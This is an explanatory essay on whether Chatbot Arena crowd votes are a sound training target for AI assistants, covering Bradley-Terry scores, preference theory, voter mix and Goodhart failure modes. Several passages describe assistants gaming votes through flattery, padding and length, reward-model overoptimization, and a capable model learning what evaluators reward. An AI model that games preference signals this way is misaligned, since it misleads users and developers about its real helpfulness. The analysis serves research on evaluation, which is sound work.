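# Is Crowd Preference a Legitimate Target for AI Assistants or a Flawed Proxy for Helpfulness?

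## What does a crowd vote record, and how does it become a target?

Chatbot Arena is a public website where anyone can ask two AI chatbots the same question and vote for the better answer. The site uses the votes to rank the language models behind the chatbots on a leaderboard, which the companies that make those models watch closely. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley opened the site in April 2023. It later became LMArena, and then Arena in January 2026.

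In a crowd vote, a member of the public chooses between two AI answers to the same prompt (the text the user types in), usually without knowing which models wrote them. Developers use these votes to judge how good a model is and to decide what the next model should be like. The second use is contested. Some people think that if real users choose an assistant's answers, it is serving them. Others think quick votes reward answers that look good, and that a developer who chases votes ends up with a worse assistant.

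*Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), the founders' paper on the platform, reports about 240,000 votes from some 90,000 people in the first nine months. By late June 2026, Arena reported a total of more than 82 million votes and 700 million conversations, with over 10 million people using the site each month.

The team announced in spring 2025 that it would become a company, and in September LMArena began selling evaluations to AI labs and other firms. When LMArena raised $150 million in January 2026, it attributed the demand to labs' need for "actionable feedback on how to improve their models". Constantin (2026) reported in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses, just became a 100 million dollar business* that annualised revenue had reached $100 million by June. In October, Arena announced another $200 million of investment at a valuation of $3.1 billion. Arena therefore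 makes its money from companies whose products it ranks. It has promised to keep the leaderboard free and to evaluate every publicly released model by the same method, regardless of commercial interest. Using the same method would treat labs fairly, but the method could still measure the wrong thing.

### One vote from start to finish

Suppose a tenant asks for help on Arena with wording a complaint to her landlord. She gets two answers from models whose names are hidden. She reads as much of them as she likes, and if she can't decide, she can send follow-up messages to the same pair. Then she votes for one answer, a tie, or "both are bad". The names appear only after she votes, and if she continues chatting, two new models answer. Arena's *How to Compare AI Models in Battle Mode*, last updated in November 2026, describes essentially the same procedure as in 2023. People can also choose which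 models to compare by name, but those votes don't count towards the rankings, according to Arena's *FAQ*.

Chiang and colleagues asked voters to choose between two answers, even though a mark out of ten would carry more information, because they reasoned that such a large and mixed group would never share a grading standard. One person might give a seven to an answer that another would give a nine, but both can say which of two answers they prefer.

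LMArena's visitors write their own prompts and vote without pay. Its *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data*, an analysis of votes from April to July 2025, found that about a quarter of prompts involved coding, 12% creative writing and 7% mathematics, and that slightly more than half were in English. The June 2026 totals come to about one vote for every eight or nine conversations, partly because many visitors just chat with a single model. LMArena also told users in June 2025 that they need not vote when unsure, so the votes presumably lean towards people who had a clear preference and cared enough to record it.

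A model's win count also depends somewhat on how the site runs the contest. When a user continues after a vote, the site gives both new models the winning answer as the conversation so far, so a model in the second round builds on text it may not have written. This affects a minority of votes, since about 70% of those in the 2025 data were the first of their session, but it changed the scores. Google's Gemini models won less often in later rounds, while Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet won more often. LMArena found that the Gemini models did better when the earlier text came from other Gemini models.

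### From votes to a score

An Arena score is a model's rating computed from many crowd votes. The method is the Bradley-Terry model, which statisticians devised in 1952 for paired comparisons. It gives each competitor one strength number and predicts the chance of a win from the difference between two numbers. On the 400-point scale that Arena borrowed from chess ratings, if model A has score *a* and model B has score *b*, then

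P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((b − a)/400))

Take a model on 1300 against a model on 1200. The exponent is −100/400, or −0.25, and 10 to the power −0.25 is about 0.56. Dividing 1 by 1.56 gives 0.64, so a 100-point lead predicts that A wins 64% of the votes that pick a winner. A 200-point lead predicts 76%, and a 400-point lead 91%. Equal scores give 50%. (Chiang and colleagues write the same curve with the constant *e* in place of 10 and no 400. Multiplying their numbers by about 174 gives the points on the leaderboard.)

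A computer finds the scores by searching for the set of numbers that makes the recorded votes most probable. Only the differences between scores affect the predictions, so adding 50 points to every model would change nothing. Arena therefore fixes one model's score and measures the rest relative to it. In its 2025 analysis, it set Mixtral 8x7B, an older open model, to 1114. A score of 1300 has meaning only in relation to other models' scores.

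A model can lead a ranking by a wide margin and still lose more than a third of its matchups with the runner-up. On the ranking of image generators that Arena (2026) published on June 3, a model from OpenAI was first at 1384 and one from Reve was second at 1280. That gap is huge for this table, where the next few models are within about a dozen points of each other, yet the formula predicts that the leader would win only about 65% of votes between the two.

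The second-placed model had only 3,455 votes, against 44,141 for the first, and its margin of error was nearly twice as wide. Such uneven counts can affect ratings. Michigan Engineering's *AI leaderboards can be trustworthy by following these tips* (2025) reports a test of several rating systems in which Bradley-Terry was accurate only when models had similar numbers of comparisons, and could rate a new model too highly. Glicko, a system used in e-sports, gave the most consistent results. Arena's vote counts are uneven because it deliberately shows new and highly ranked models more often. The founders' method corrects for the uneven mix by giving less weight to votes from pairs that the site shows often, but it can't make up for a shortage of votes, which is why the margin of error is important for a new model.

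More votes will fix that problem, but they won't recover two things each vote leaves out, which are how strongly the user felt and why. The public dataset's field for the winner has four possible values: the first model, the second, a tie, or both bad. None of its key fields records the strength of the preference or the reason for it. Suppose two models each win 64 of 100 votes against the same opponent, all narrowly. One also loses the other 36 narrowly, while the other's 36 losing answers would each have wiped the user's files. Both models get the same score. The vote also looks the same whether the user picked an answer because it was correct, because it was shorter, or because it opened with a compliment. Arena does store the length and formatting of each answer, and uses them for style control, a statistical adjustment that estimates what a model would score if presentation were equal.

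### Three routes from vote to target

In June 2025 the leaderboard LMArena told its users that their preferences had "already changed how models are trained" and "which ones get released". Votes can have these effects in three main ways.

The simplest way to target the vote is selection, in which a developer enters several versions of a model under codenames and releases one that does well. Google's image model Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, for instance, first appeared on the site as "Nano Banana". Developers have tested models this way since March 2024, and the public table shows only the released version's score.

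Developers can also use the votes to train an assistant, usually by first training a reward model to predict human preferences. The reward model uses the Bradley-Terry formula again, but now each answer gets its own score. The developer shows the reward model a prompt and two answers, and adjusts it until the difference between the two scores predicts which answer people chose. The assistant then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. People don't vote on these new answers, so the assistant learns from predictions of what they would choose.

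Arena tells users in *How It Works* that it shares some of their feedback with developers "to help them build better models", and it has put large sets of votes online for anyone to use. In October 2026 it also described training image generators itself, using 5 million of its votes and explicit written criteria. One of them, FLUX.2-dev, rose to second place on Arena's live image ranking. The written criteria must have contributed to the rise, so it is hard to judge how much the votes did. The ranking is also based on votes, so a model trained on votes would be expected to rise in it, and the rise doesn't show whether people found the pictures more useful.

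The third route is for developers to read through wins and losses, notice what users like, and rewrite the model's standing instructions or training examples by hand to match. According to LMArena, companies that test on the site learn "which phrasing sounds more helpful" and "what tone feels more human". Some of what they learn is good manners, and some is surface appeal, meaning features such as length, bold text, emoji and a cheerful tone that can win votes whether or not the content is better.

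The routes differ in optimisation pressure, meaning how hard a developer trains or selects a model to raise a score. A developer who picks the best of five versions gets only behaviour that one of them already has, while a long training run against a reward model can give an assistant habits that none of its earlier versions had.

### What "helpful" could mean

People on both sides of the argument say they want helpful assistants, but they often mean different things by "helpful". Suppose a man asks whether he can deduct the cost of his home office from his taxes. One answer is yes, with a tidy list of items. The other is that it depends on whether he is an employee or self-employed, with a question about which applies. He likes the first answer and votes for it. The answer a user picks on the spot like this is the user's immediate choice.

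He might have voted the other way if he had first spent twenty minutes on the tax authority's website. The informed choice is the answer the same user would pick after checking the facts and having time to think. He still chooses by his own standards, and no expert overrules him.

Later benefit is how well the user fares after relying on the answer, such as whether the deduction is accepted or leads to a penalty in the spring. It can differ even from informed choice. A student up at midnight may prefer a finished essay even though she knows it will teach her nothing.

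A crowd vote measures the first of these directly. It can only be a proxy, or measurable stand-in, for the other two, informed choice and later benefit. In July 2026, after labelling more than 2 million claims as true or false, Arena introduced a ranking that combines votes with these labels, which get a weight of 25% by default. This brings the ranking closer to measuring informed choice, but Arena sets one weight for everybody, while an informed voter would decide for herself how much an error matters. Arena's *How to see AI Rankings in Factuality Leaderboards* also explains that visitors must switch the ranking on. The ranking is even further from measuring later benefit, because users vote before they have done anything with the answer.

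Developers' own statements go beyond the first sense. Anthropic publishes a constitution that describes how its Claude models should behave, and also uses it to train them. In the January 2026 version, the company asks the model to attend to what a person wants right now, the deeper goals behind the request, and the person's long-term wellbeing. It accepts people's reliance on the model if they would endorse that reliance on reflection, which is close to a test of informed choice. Arena's founders started from a simpler standard, with Chiang and colleagues calling human satisfaction "the ultimate end-to-end metric" on slides presenting the platform in 2024.

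### The dispute

Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, is the observation that a measure tends to stop tracking its goal once it becomes a target. Raising the measure without serving the goal then earns the same reward as serving the goal, and is often easier.

Defenders of the vote would say that critics who raise this worry have the wrong goal in mind. In their view, an assistant exists for the people who use it, and those people know what they came for. No expert panel or fixed exam is therefore a better guide to what helps them than millions of users voting on answers to their own questions, with the brand names hidden. LMArena takes this position, writing that if testing helps models optimise for the preferences of millions of people, "that's a positive thing!"

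Critics would say that people vote too early. A voter hasn't checked the answer or acted on it, and often she asked because she didn't know, so she can mistake a confident tone or flattery for quality. This adds some error when votes are used only to measure assistants, which may be tolerable. But once developers train an assistant to win votes, they also reward it for these mistakes, and it gets better at using tone and flattery to cause them.

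Both sides can accept that people mean their votes and that votes contain some information about quality. They disagree on the factual question of whether people's immediate choices stay correlated with their informed choices and later benefit when developers optimize heavily for the immediate choices.

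## Why might winning the vote simply be serving users?

Arena's founders turned to votes because they saw no other way to grade much of what people ask chatbots to do. In Latent Space's 2024 podcast interview *In the Arena*, Wei-Lin Chiang gave the example of asking a model to write an email, where there is no right answer to compare the result with. His colleague Anastasios Angelopoulos said researchers could build a good test of historical facts, and fifty more tests of other things, but he still didn't see how fixed tests could cover everything people want from a chatbot.

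Many everyday requests resemble the email. *Estimating Consumer Preferences for LLMs* (Caoui, 2025) cites OpenAI's figures for about 1.1 million ChatGPT conversations from May 2024 to June 2025. Practical guidance and writing each made up 28%, and seeking information 21%. Coding and mathematics, where a program can often check the result, together made up less than 8%. A good answer to a request for guidance depends partly on facts and partly on what the user wants, such as how much detail a nervous first-time cook would like.

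### The case for the vote

Suppose a woman asks for help with a message to her brother about their father's care. She knows that she and her brother quarrelled last month and that he never reads past the third line, but an expert grader would see only her prompt. When she picks one of two drafts, she uses knowledge the grader lacks, and she is the one who has to send the message.

Defenders can also argue that clear and pleasant presentation is part of a good answer. Someone comparing four phone contracts needs a table more than four paragraphs. Caoui found that tables help an answer most when people want information or practical guidance, and help little or even hurt in writing tasks. If voters simply liked how tables look, they should favour them in every task. Voters also tend to favour more complex language in mathematics and coding and simpler language in practical guidance. Both patterns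 are what we would expect if voters wanted answers they could use.

The moral argument is against paternalism, or overriding a user's choice for her own good. An expert who marks down the answer she picked needs a reason to think he knows what is good for her better than she does. Angelopoulos agreed in the interview that voters have biases, but said "It's not clear whether that's good or bad", and that the team tries not to make value judgements about these biases. Arena offers style control to people who want it, and he pointed out that some people don't. On this view, liking bullet points is a preference like any other.

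The argument that winning the vote serves users is strong for tastes and much weaker for mistakes of fact. John Stuart Mill opposed interfering with people for their own good, but in *On Liberty* (1859) he made an exception for a man about to step onto an unsafe bridge. If there is no time to warn the man, a bystander may pull him back, because the man doesn't want to fall in the river. A grader who marks down an answer for giving the wrong dose of a medicine is similarly protecting users from a mistake they don't want to make, while a grader who thinks people ought to prefer plain prose is objecting to their taste.

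Respect for users' choices also supports crowd votes less than it seems to, because most people who use an assistant have never voted on Arena. If a developer trains the assistant on votes, those people get one that suits the voters' taste. Respecting their choices would mean letting them pick an assistant, or set its style, for themselves.

### What the votes would be worth

Economists have a method for turning choices into a measure of benefit, and El Hadi Caoui of the University of Toronto applied it to Arena's public votes from summer 2024 and from April to July 2025. He gives each answer a utility, a number for how much the voter likes it. The utility adds up measured features of the answer (such as its length, lists, tables and tone), features of the model that wrote it (such as its scores on standard tests), and a random part for everything else. The voter picks the answer with the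 higher utility, or "both are bad" if neither clears a threshold, whose average Caoui sets at zero. Leaving ties aside, if V_A and V_B are the predictable parts of the two utilities, then

P(A wins) = exp(V_A) / (1 + exp(V_A) + exp(V_B))

The 1 stands for the "both are bad" option. Without it, the formula is the Bradley-Terry curve. Caoui fits the weights on all these features to the votes, much as Arena fits its scores, but lets the weights vary with the prompt and from person to person.

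He then estimates consumer surplus, which is what a product is worth to its users beyond what they pay for it. In his model, the surplus from a set of *n* models on one prompt is the utility a user can expect from the best of them:

surplus = ln(exp(V_1) + exp(V_2) + ... + exp(V_n)) + a constant

Caoui averages this surplus over simulated users and over a mix of prompts that matches ChatGPT's, since Arena's mix is unusual. He compares the models on the market in July 2024 with those of July 2025. If people pick the best model for every prompt, the average surplus rises from 4.60 to 6.35 units, or 38%. If each person stays with one company, it rises from 3.38 to 5.21, or 54%. Caoui applies these percentages to a survey finding that the average American user valued these tools at $98 a month in 2024, and estimates a gain of $37 to $53 a month for each user.

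To find out how much of the gain came from more capable models, he reran the calculation with the 2025 models but gave all their answers the average presentation of 2024. With free switching the surplus then reached 5.66, which is 61% of the way from 4.60 to 6.35. He credits that share to model intelligence and the remaining 39% to tone, formatting, length and readability. For people who stay with one company, the share for intelligence is 58%. With free switching, the results by type of request were:

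| Type of request | Rise in surplus | Share credited to intelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Coding | 35% | 71% |
| Mathematics | 45% | 68% |
| Writing | 35% | 65% |
| Seeking information | 40% | 60% |
| Casual conversation | 40% | 57% |
| Practical guidance | 39% | 56% |
| All | 38% | 61% |

These results give defenders of the vote considerable support. Voters who couldn't see the models' names still tended to pick answers from the models that score highest on tests with answer keys, and most of the estimated gain came from capability.

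The exact figures are less certain. The percentages depend on where zero lies, and Caoui puts it at the point where a voter would call an answer bad. If zero were two units lower, the same rise of 1.75 units would be 27%, and the dollar figure would also be smaller. The share for intelligence also includes the arrival of new models. The formula counts variety as a benefit, so doubling the number of equally good models adds ln 2, or about 0.69 units, even if no model has improved. Counting length as presentation could instead understate intelligence's share, since Caoui notes that long answers may win because they are more complete. He also warns that Arena's visitors may notice differences that most people would miss, which would make his estimates of the gain too high.

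All of the figures depend on the assumption that people choose what is valuable to them. Voters tended to mark down tentative answers whatever the topic, so in Caoui's calculation a model that stops writing "this might help" makes its users better off, even when the doubt was justified. The 39% for presentation is a real gain worth many dollars a month if voters were right about what was good for them, but some of it is worth nothing if they were wrong.

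### The argument in five premises

Spelled out, the case for treating votes as service to users needs five premises:

1. The choice shows what the user wants.
2. The user is informed enough to choose well.
3. Getting what she wants benefits her.
4. The people who vote resemble the people who use assistants.
5. Wins can be summed across people.

If all of them hold, a model that wins more votes does its users more good. They don't hold equally well.

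### What a choice reveals

The idea that people's choices show what they prefer is called revealed preference, and economists have used it since Paul Samuelson proposed it in 1938. It spares them from guessing what goes on in people's minds. Amartya Sen objected in the 1970s that they still have to guess, because they can infer a preference from a choice only by assuming something about what the person believed and was trying to do.

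In *Who Defines "Best"?*, Jung, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied 135,634 Arena votes from 2025 and found over 1,000 prompts that were only a greeting, such as "hi there". Voters named a winner 79% of the time on these prompts, compared with 73% across all prompts, even though the two replies often barely differed. Some may have liked the warmer hello, but others probably clicked at random to see which models they had been talking to. Random clicks do little harm because they mostly cancel out and only make the models look closer than they are.

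Voters' mistakes don't cancel out if they lean the same way. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) point out that the usual models of choice treat people's errors as random noise, while psychologists have found that they follow patterns. For instance, the wording of an option can change what people choose. Choices alone can't separate preferences from errors. The paper cites a result that the same behaviour fits both a person who pursues what she wants and one who absurdly pursues the opposite. Anyone who infers what voters want from their votes must therefore assume something about how voters make mistakes.

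Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also argue that when people compare answers, they usually judge how good each one is of its kind, such as how well it follows the instructions, rather than whether it is good for them overall. For narrow tasks, the difference may not matter much. The researchers accept that people planning a trip or doing homework can weigh correctness against length, and that a single score can capture the result. But they doubt that such scores would still be a good guide for an assistant that helps someone with everything over many years.

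So the first premise holds up fairly well if "what the user wants" means the answer she prefers for her current task.

### Information and benefit

Economists who base welfare on preferences have long known that people can want things by mistake. In a 1977 essay on morality and rational behaviour, John Harsanyi argued that only people's true preferences should count, rather than the ones they show. True preferences are those people would have if they knew the relevant facts, reasoned carefully and were in a fit state to choose.

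How closely votes match informed choices depends on what the user asked. A user is the best judge of whether a birthday message sounds like her, and checking facts wouldn't change her mind. If she asks whether two medicines are safe together, both answers may look fine to her even if one is wrong. Even in mathematics, where voters could check the answers, Jung and colleagues found that voters picked the right answer 74% of the time when just one of the two was right. The second premise holds for much writing and conversation, but fails often enough elsewhere to matter.

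Informed choice is hard to apply because somebody has to work out what an informed user would choose. If the developer guesses, this can bring back the paternalism that the vote was meant to avoid. A company could decide that any sensible person would want shorter answers and call that the user's informed preference. The safest remedy is to give some voters the facts and more time, then ask them again, so that they still make the choice.

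Even an informed choice may not be for the chooser's own good. Sen argued in *Rational Fools* (1977) that people sometimes act out of commitment, doing what they think is right at a cost to themselves. A manager might prefer the draft that is fairer to an employee over the one that protects her own position. Satisfying her preference is therefore different from making her better off, though that is no reason to ignore her choice. In *Preference, Value, Choice, and Welfare* (2012), the philosopher Daniel Hausman treats preferences as good evidence of what benefits people only when they are choosing for their own benefit and are good judges of it.

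Preferences can also change to fit what people are used to. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues take this point from Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum, who wrote about people accepting poor conditions because they have known nothing better. They extend it to addictive surroundings. The new preference isn't better informed than the old one, so we can't use Harsanyi's test to decide which to satisfy. An assistant could get its users used to constant praise and then win their votes by supplying it, so satisfying their current preferences would reward the assistant for having changed them.

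The critique's alternative is to hold an assistant to the standards of its role, as people do with a doctor or lawyer, whatever a particular client would like to hear. Everyone affected would negotiate those standards. This approach works well against assistants that flatter users, but the negotiation is hard. If it never takes place, the developer will write the standards alone, and defenders of the vote can fairly reply that millions of strangers are a better check on a company than its own idea of a good assistant.

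### Who votes

Arena's founders have never said that their voters are typical. Angelopoulos described them to Latent Space as enthusiasts and people who like games, then said, "We represent the people that come and vote." Chiang called them early adopters and said 20 to 30% were developers. Their prompts fit that description, with coding and mathematics making up nearly three times as large a share of Arena's English prompts as of ChatGPT conversations, by Caoui's count.

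Many visitors are also there to test the models. The 2025 data contain 205 versions of "How many r's are in 'strawberry'?", a well-known trap for chatbots. People who ask this don't need the answer and lose nothing if it is bad, so they may reward cleverness or charm where someone with a real problem would want to be sure the answer was right.

The unusual mix of topics matters because some topics rank the models quite differently from the overall ranking. Jung and colleagues sorted the prompts into 53 categories and compared each category's ranking with the overall one using a rank correlation, which is 1 when two orders match exactly and 0 when they are unrelated. The correlation was above 0.93 for home maintenance, so a person fixing a tap can rely on the overall ranking. For data processing and analysis it was only 0.60. None of the eight Claude models in the data made the overall top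 20, but three were in the top five for data processing. Minimax-m1 was 19th overall and first in mathematics.

A developer can correct for topics by giving each kind of prompt the weight it has among real users, as Caoui did. But this can't correct for who is voting. If a programmer votes on a bedtime story, giving that vote more weight still counts a programmer's preference. Jung and colleagues worry most about questions of value, where a change in who votes could change which models win, but their evidence is weak. In 81 votes on political and historical disputes where one answer took a side and voters named a winner, the one-sided answer won 54% of the time, which could easily be chance.

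The fourth premise is therefore the easiest to test and partly fix. A company could recruit a sample of ordinary users and see whether they vote differently.

### Adding up the wins

Suppose an assistant for software questions starts leaving out the small steps in its instructions. Sixty-four experienced users each save one minute, but 36 beginners can't follow the shorter version and each lose an hour. In total, users save 64 minutes and lose 2,160. Everyone notices right away and votes accordingly, so the new version still wins 64 to 36, which is a lead of 100 points by the formula for Arena scores.

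Everyone in this example correctly voted for the version that was better for them, and the voters can be exactly the people who use the assistant, so the first four premises all hold. The vote still picks the worse version because it counts the people on each side but not how much each of them gains or loses. With a 64 to 36 split, users lose more than they gain overall if the average loss is more than about 1.8 times the average gain.

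Harsanyi also famously argued that society should add up people's wellbeing, but this requires comparing the size of one person's gain with another's loss, and votes don't provide a way to do that. Caoui infers utilities from how reliably a feature sways votes, so a small convenience that everyone notices can receive a high utility even though it benefits each person only slightly.

Defenders can reasonably reply that elections also give every vote equal weight, partly because nobody trusts a politician to measure how much each voter cares. Over many kinds of request, the people with more at stake may also win about as often as they lose, so the differences average out. That reply works unless one group is regularly outvoted and regularly has more at stake. Such groups could include beginners, people who read in a second language, and people who use a screen reader.

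How often a majority outvotes a minority depends on how much people's tastes differ. Caoui found that tastes for capability vary more from prompt to prompt than from person to person, while tastes for formatting, readability and tone vary more from person to person. In one version of his model, the average weight on having a table is 0.21, with a standard deviation of 0.85 between people. If tastes follow a bell curve, as he assumes, about 40% of people would rather not have the table on a typical prompt. The same calculation gives 47% for emoji. For his index of intelligence, the average is 0.34 and the standard deviation only 0.08, so almost nobody would prefer a lower score. Adding up votes therefore overrides far fewer people's preferences when models differ in ability than when they differ in style.

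In *Personalized Benchmarking*, Gârbacea, Wang and Tan (2026) ranked models separately for each of the 115 people in an early Arena dataset who had voted at least 25 times, using only that person's votes, and compared each ranking with the overall one. The average correlation was 0.43 when the rankings used Elo, the chess rating method, and 0.04 when they used Bradley-Terry. Taken at face value, the second figure means that the public ranking is almost no help in predicting which models a typical user will like.

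It's too early to believe that. Some of these people had cast as few as 25 votes on 20 models, which can form 190 pairs. Even people with identical tastes would get very different rankings from so few votes, and the wide gap between the two methods on the same data also suggests a lot of noise. Gârbacea and colleagues got better evidence from a second test, where they predicted a person's ratings of the models from the topics and writing style of her prompts. This cut the error by 35% for Elo and 12% for Bradley-Terry, compared with predicting the average for everyone. So some of the differences between people are probably real, though the test group had only 18 people.

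If tastes do differ, collecting more votes of the same kind won't reveal how. *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues, 2026) shows this with two imaginary populations and six models, *a* to *f*. In one population, 60% of people rank the models from *a* down to *f*, and the other 40% rank them in reverse. The other population has ten equal groups with ten different orders, chosen so that the vote between any two models splits the same way in both populations. Bradley-Terry therefore gives both the same ranking, with *a*, *b* and *c* on top. Everyone's favourite is among those three in the population with ten groups, but in the divided one they are the three models that 40% of people like least.

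Haghtalab and colleagues propose a fairness test for such rankings. The top five models fail if more than a fifth of users prefer some model outside the five to all of those inside, because a group that large deserves a place. For the top four the threshold is a quarter, and so on for other cut-offs. They ran the test on simulated users built from Arena data, with one cluster of users for each of the 20 largest prompt categories. When users within a cluster were very alike, the Bradley-Terry ranking failed at the top four and top five. When they were moderately alike, it failed only at the top five, and when they varied a lot, it passed at every cut-off. So the unfairness is possible with realistic numbers, but it was limited to a few cut-offs, and nobody has yet shown it with real voters.

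The scores also assume that one number per model is enough to predict every matchup. If A's record against other models implies that it should beat B 60% of the time, it should do so when the two meet. Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, tested this assumption on 1.8 million Arena votes and found that it fails for closely related models. Llama 3 70B beat the smaller Llama 3 8B in 64.7% of the votes that picked a winner, while their records against the same other models implied 60.3%. For different versions of one model, votes were 1.37 times as decisive as the scores predicted, which turns a predicted 70% win rate into 76%.

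This is probably because voters comparing two similar answers can focus on the few details that differ, so the better one wins more consistently. Differences between voters could produce the same pattern, and Bakshi and colleagues say they can't tell the two explanations apart using Arena's data. The failure barely affects the public ranking, because about 89% of votes are between unrelated models. When they corrected for it, no model's score changed by more than 8 points. It matters more to a developer comparing a new version of a model with the old one, since the two are closely related. Their simulations suggest that the developer should collect votes directly between the two versions, and that about 260 votes would typically be enough to estimate the win rate to within three percentage points.

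## When does raising a vote share stop raising helpfulness?

Suppose a developer collects those votes and finds that people prefer the new version of her assistant 60% of the time. She wants to conclude that the new version is also more helpful, meaning that users would still prefer it after checking the facts, or would do better with it. Caoui's results give that conclusion some support, because voters tended to pick the models that score highest on tests with answer keys.

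A correlation like that is good evidence about the answers people have already compared, but weaker evidence about what happens when a developer aims for votes. The reason is that the developer will then pick the most unusual answers from a large set, or train a model to write kinds of answers nobody has voted on.

### Four ways for a proxy to fail

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, sort the possible failures into four forms: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

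Regressional failure is the mildest kind, and nobody can avoid it entirely. Any imperfect score contains some error, so whoever picks the highest scorer is partly picking for error. In an example from *Embedded Agency* (2019), a coach who chooses basketball players by height alone will probably get a better team than one who chooses at random, but not the best team available. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, showed the same thing on Arena by entering one model twice without telling the site. The two identical copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models in between. A lab that published only the better result would gain 17 points without improving the model. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points. If those are the usual 95% margins, the best of 27 identical copies would score about 20 points too high on average. Meta tested that many private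 versions before Llama 4.

In an extremal failure, pursuing a high score produces answers unlike those for which the score was a good guide. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) give length as an example in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Their own models at OpenAI wrote very long answers where people would have preferred short ones. Suppose voters have compared answers of 100 to 600 words and usually liked the longer one. A reward model trained on their votes may score a 3,000-word answer highest. Manheim and Garrabrant describe two ways this can happen. The benefit of length may have been shrinking all along, but too gradually to notice below 600 words. Or the effect of length may change suddenly, for instance if voters read answers that fit on one screen but skim longer ones and judge them by their headings.

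Causal failure occurs when a feature and quality were correlated only because something else caused both. Models that look things up tend to give correct answers and include links, so voters may learn to trust links. If a developer then trains her model to add links, it adds them without doing the research.

The adversarial form involves somebody with other goals. Arena wants to know which model is best, while each lab wants its own model to rank first. A lab could enter a version tuned for voters and sell a different one, or teach its staff to recognise phrases its model often uses and vote for it. Manheim and Garrabrant call some of these cases cobra effects, after a story about colonial India in which officials paid for dead cobras and people started breeding them. A capable enough AI model could also be the adversary, by working out what its evaluators reward. Gao and colleagues thought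 the models of 2022 were too weak to do this and warned that their results might not apply to stronger ones.

The four forms often occur together, but they need different remedies. *Embedded Agency* treats the regressional form as the easiest to handle, since anyone who knows roughly how noisy a score is can lower the winner's score accordingly. Extremal failure is harder to predict because nothing looks wrong until the change.

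### A target that overstates progress

A simple calculation shows how harmless the regressional form can be. Suppose a model's vote score is its helpfulness plus an independent error, both normally distributed with a variance of 1. A developer makes 16 versions and releases the one with the highest score.

The variances add up to 2, so the scores have a standard deviation of √2, or 1.41. The best of 16 draws from a bell curve lies on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, which puts the winner's score 1.77 × 1.41 = 2.50 units above the average version. Helpfulness and error vary equally, so each contributes half of the lead, and the winner is only 1.25 units more helpful than average. In general,

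expected gain in helpfulness = gain in score × Var(helpfulness) / (Var(helpfulness) + Var(error))

The developer thinks she has gained twice as much as she has. She has still done well, because choosing by votes gained her 71% of the 1.77 units she would have gained by measuring helpfulness directly. If she makes 1,000 versions, the winner's score is 4.58 units above average and its helpfulness is 2.29 units above average. Noisier votes make the gain in helpfulness smaller but don't turn it into a loss. With an error variance of 4, the best of 16 versions gains 3.95 units of score and 0.79 of helpfulness.

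Part of the error in votes may be a lasting taste that more votes won't remove, such as a liking for a certain tone that has nothing to do with how useful an answer is. Even with that taste, raising the vote share in this example still raises helpfulness. Defenders of the vote can accept that votes are full of error and still be right to aim for them, provided the error is like the error in this example.

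### When appeal competes with content

The error behaves quite differently if the things that win votes use up effort that could have gone into a better answer. Suppose a developer has one unit of effort, and puts a share *x* into content and the rest into appeal. Content comes to √x and appeal to √(1−x), so the first bit of effort on either achieves the most. Voters reward both, giving appeal a weight of *k*, while helpfulness is content minus half of appeal:

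votes = √x + k√(1−x)

helpfulness = √x − ½√(1−x)

Padding and flattery can win a response more votes while making it less helpful. Padding wastes the reader's time, and flattery can make a bad plan feel sound, which was a common complaint about the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in 2025.

A developer who wants to maximize votes shifts effort until a little more would add as many votes in content as elsewhere. The share of effort spent on content is then x = 1/(1+k²), and helpfulness is (1 − k/2)/√(1+k²). If she put all her effort into content, votes and helpfulness would both be 1 for any *k*.

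| Weight voters give appeal (k) | Share of effort on content | Votes | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 1.12 | 0.67 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 1.41 | 0.35 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 2.24 | 0.00 |

The k = 0.5 row is the most worrying. Those voters care twice as much about content as about appeal, which sounds sensible, yet the developer still gives up a third of the assistant's helpfulness to raise its vote score by 12%.

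Whether tuning for votes does harm also depends on where the assistant starts. With k = 1, an assistant that puts 10% of its effort into content and one that puts in 90% get the same vote score, 1.26, but their helpfulness is −0.16 and 0.79. Tuning for votes moves both to a helpfulness of 0.35, which improves the first assistant and makes the second much less helpful.

In the same model, chasing votes could do damage even when votes correlate perfectly with helpfulness. If the developer's total effort grows each year, as better hardware and research allow, votes and helpfulness rise together. Four times the effort doubles every quantity in the table, so with k = 1 votes go from 1.41 to 2.83 and helpfulness from 0.35 to 0.71. But the assistant is still far less helpful than it could have been, because the developer needs eight units of effort to reach the helpfulness she could have had with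 one. Steady improvement in assistants is therefore poor evidence that chasing votes does no harm.

Defenders can dispute that appeal is harmful, since a clear table or a kind tone can be a real benefit. If each unit of appeal adds *c* to helpfulness instead of subtracting a half, a developer who maximizes votes achieves helpfulness of (1 + ck)/√(1+k²). This is the best possible result when *c* equals *k*, meaning that voters value appeal at exactly what it is worth. Maximizing votes still beats ignoring appeal if *c* is above 0.41 when k = 1, or above 0.24 when k = 0.5. So voters can overrate appeal by a factor of about two before the developer would do better to ignore it.

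### What votes leave out

Leaving something out of a score can do as much harm as giving it the wrong weight. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) model a machine that divides limited resources among several things a person values but is scored on only some of them. They prove that if the machine settles on a final state, everything left out of the score ends up at its lowest possible level, because the machine can raise its score by moving any remaining resources from an omitted item to one that counts.

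Their example is a website that ranks posts. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the wellbeing of the community, but they tell the system to pursue only revenue and engagement. Total value rises at first, then levels off and falls, and the same happens if the system pursues any other two of the four goals. Another of their theorems gives conditions under which the person must eventually lose, whatever route the machine takes. Loosely, the conditions are that raising any one item indefinitely requires lowering another, that this trade eventually becomes a bad one, and that the omitted items can fall far enough to outweigh the gains.

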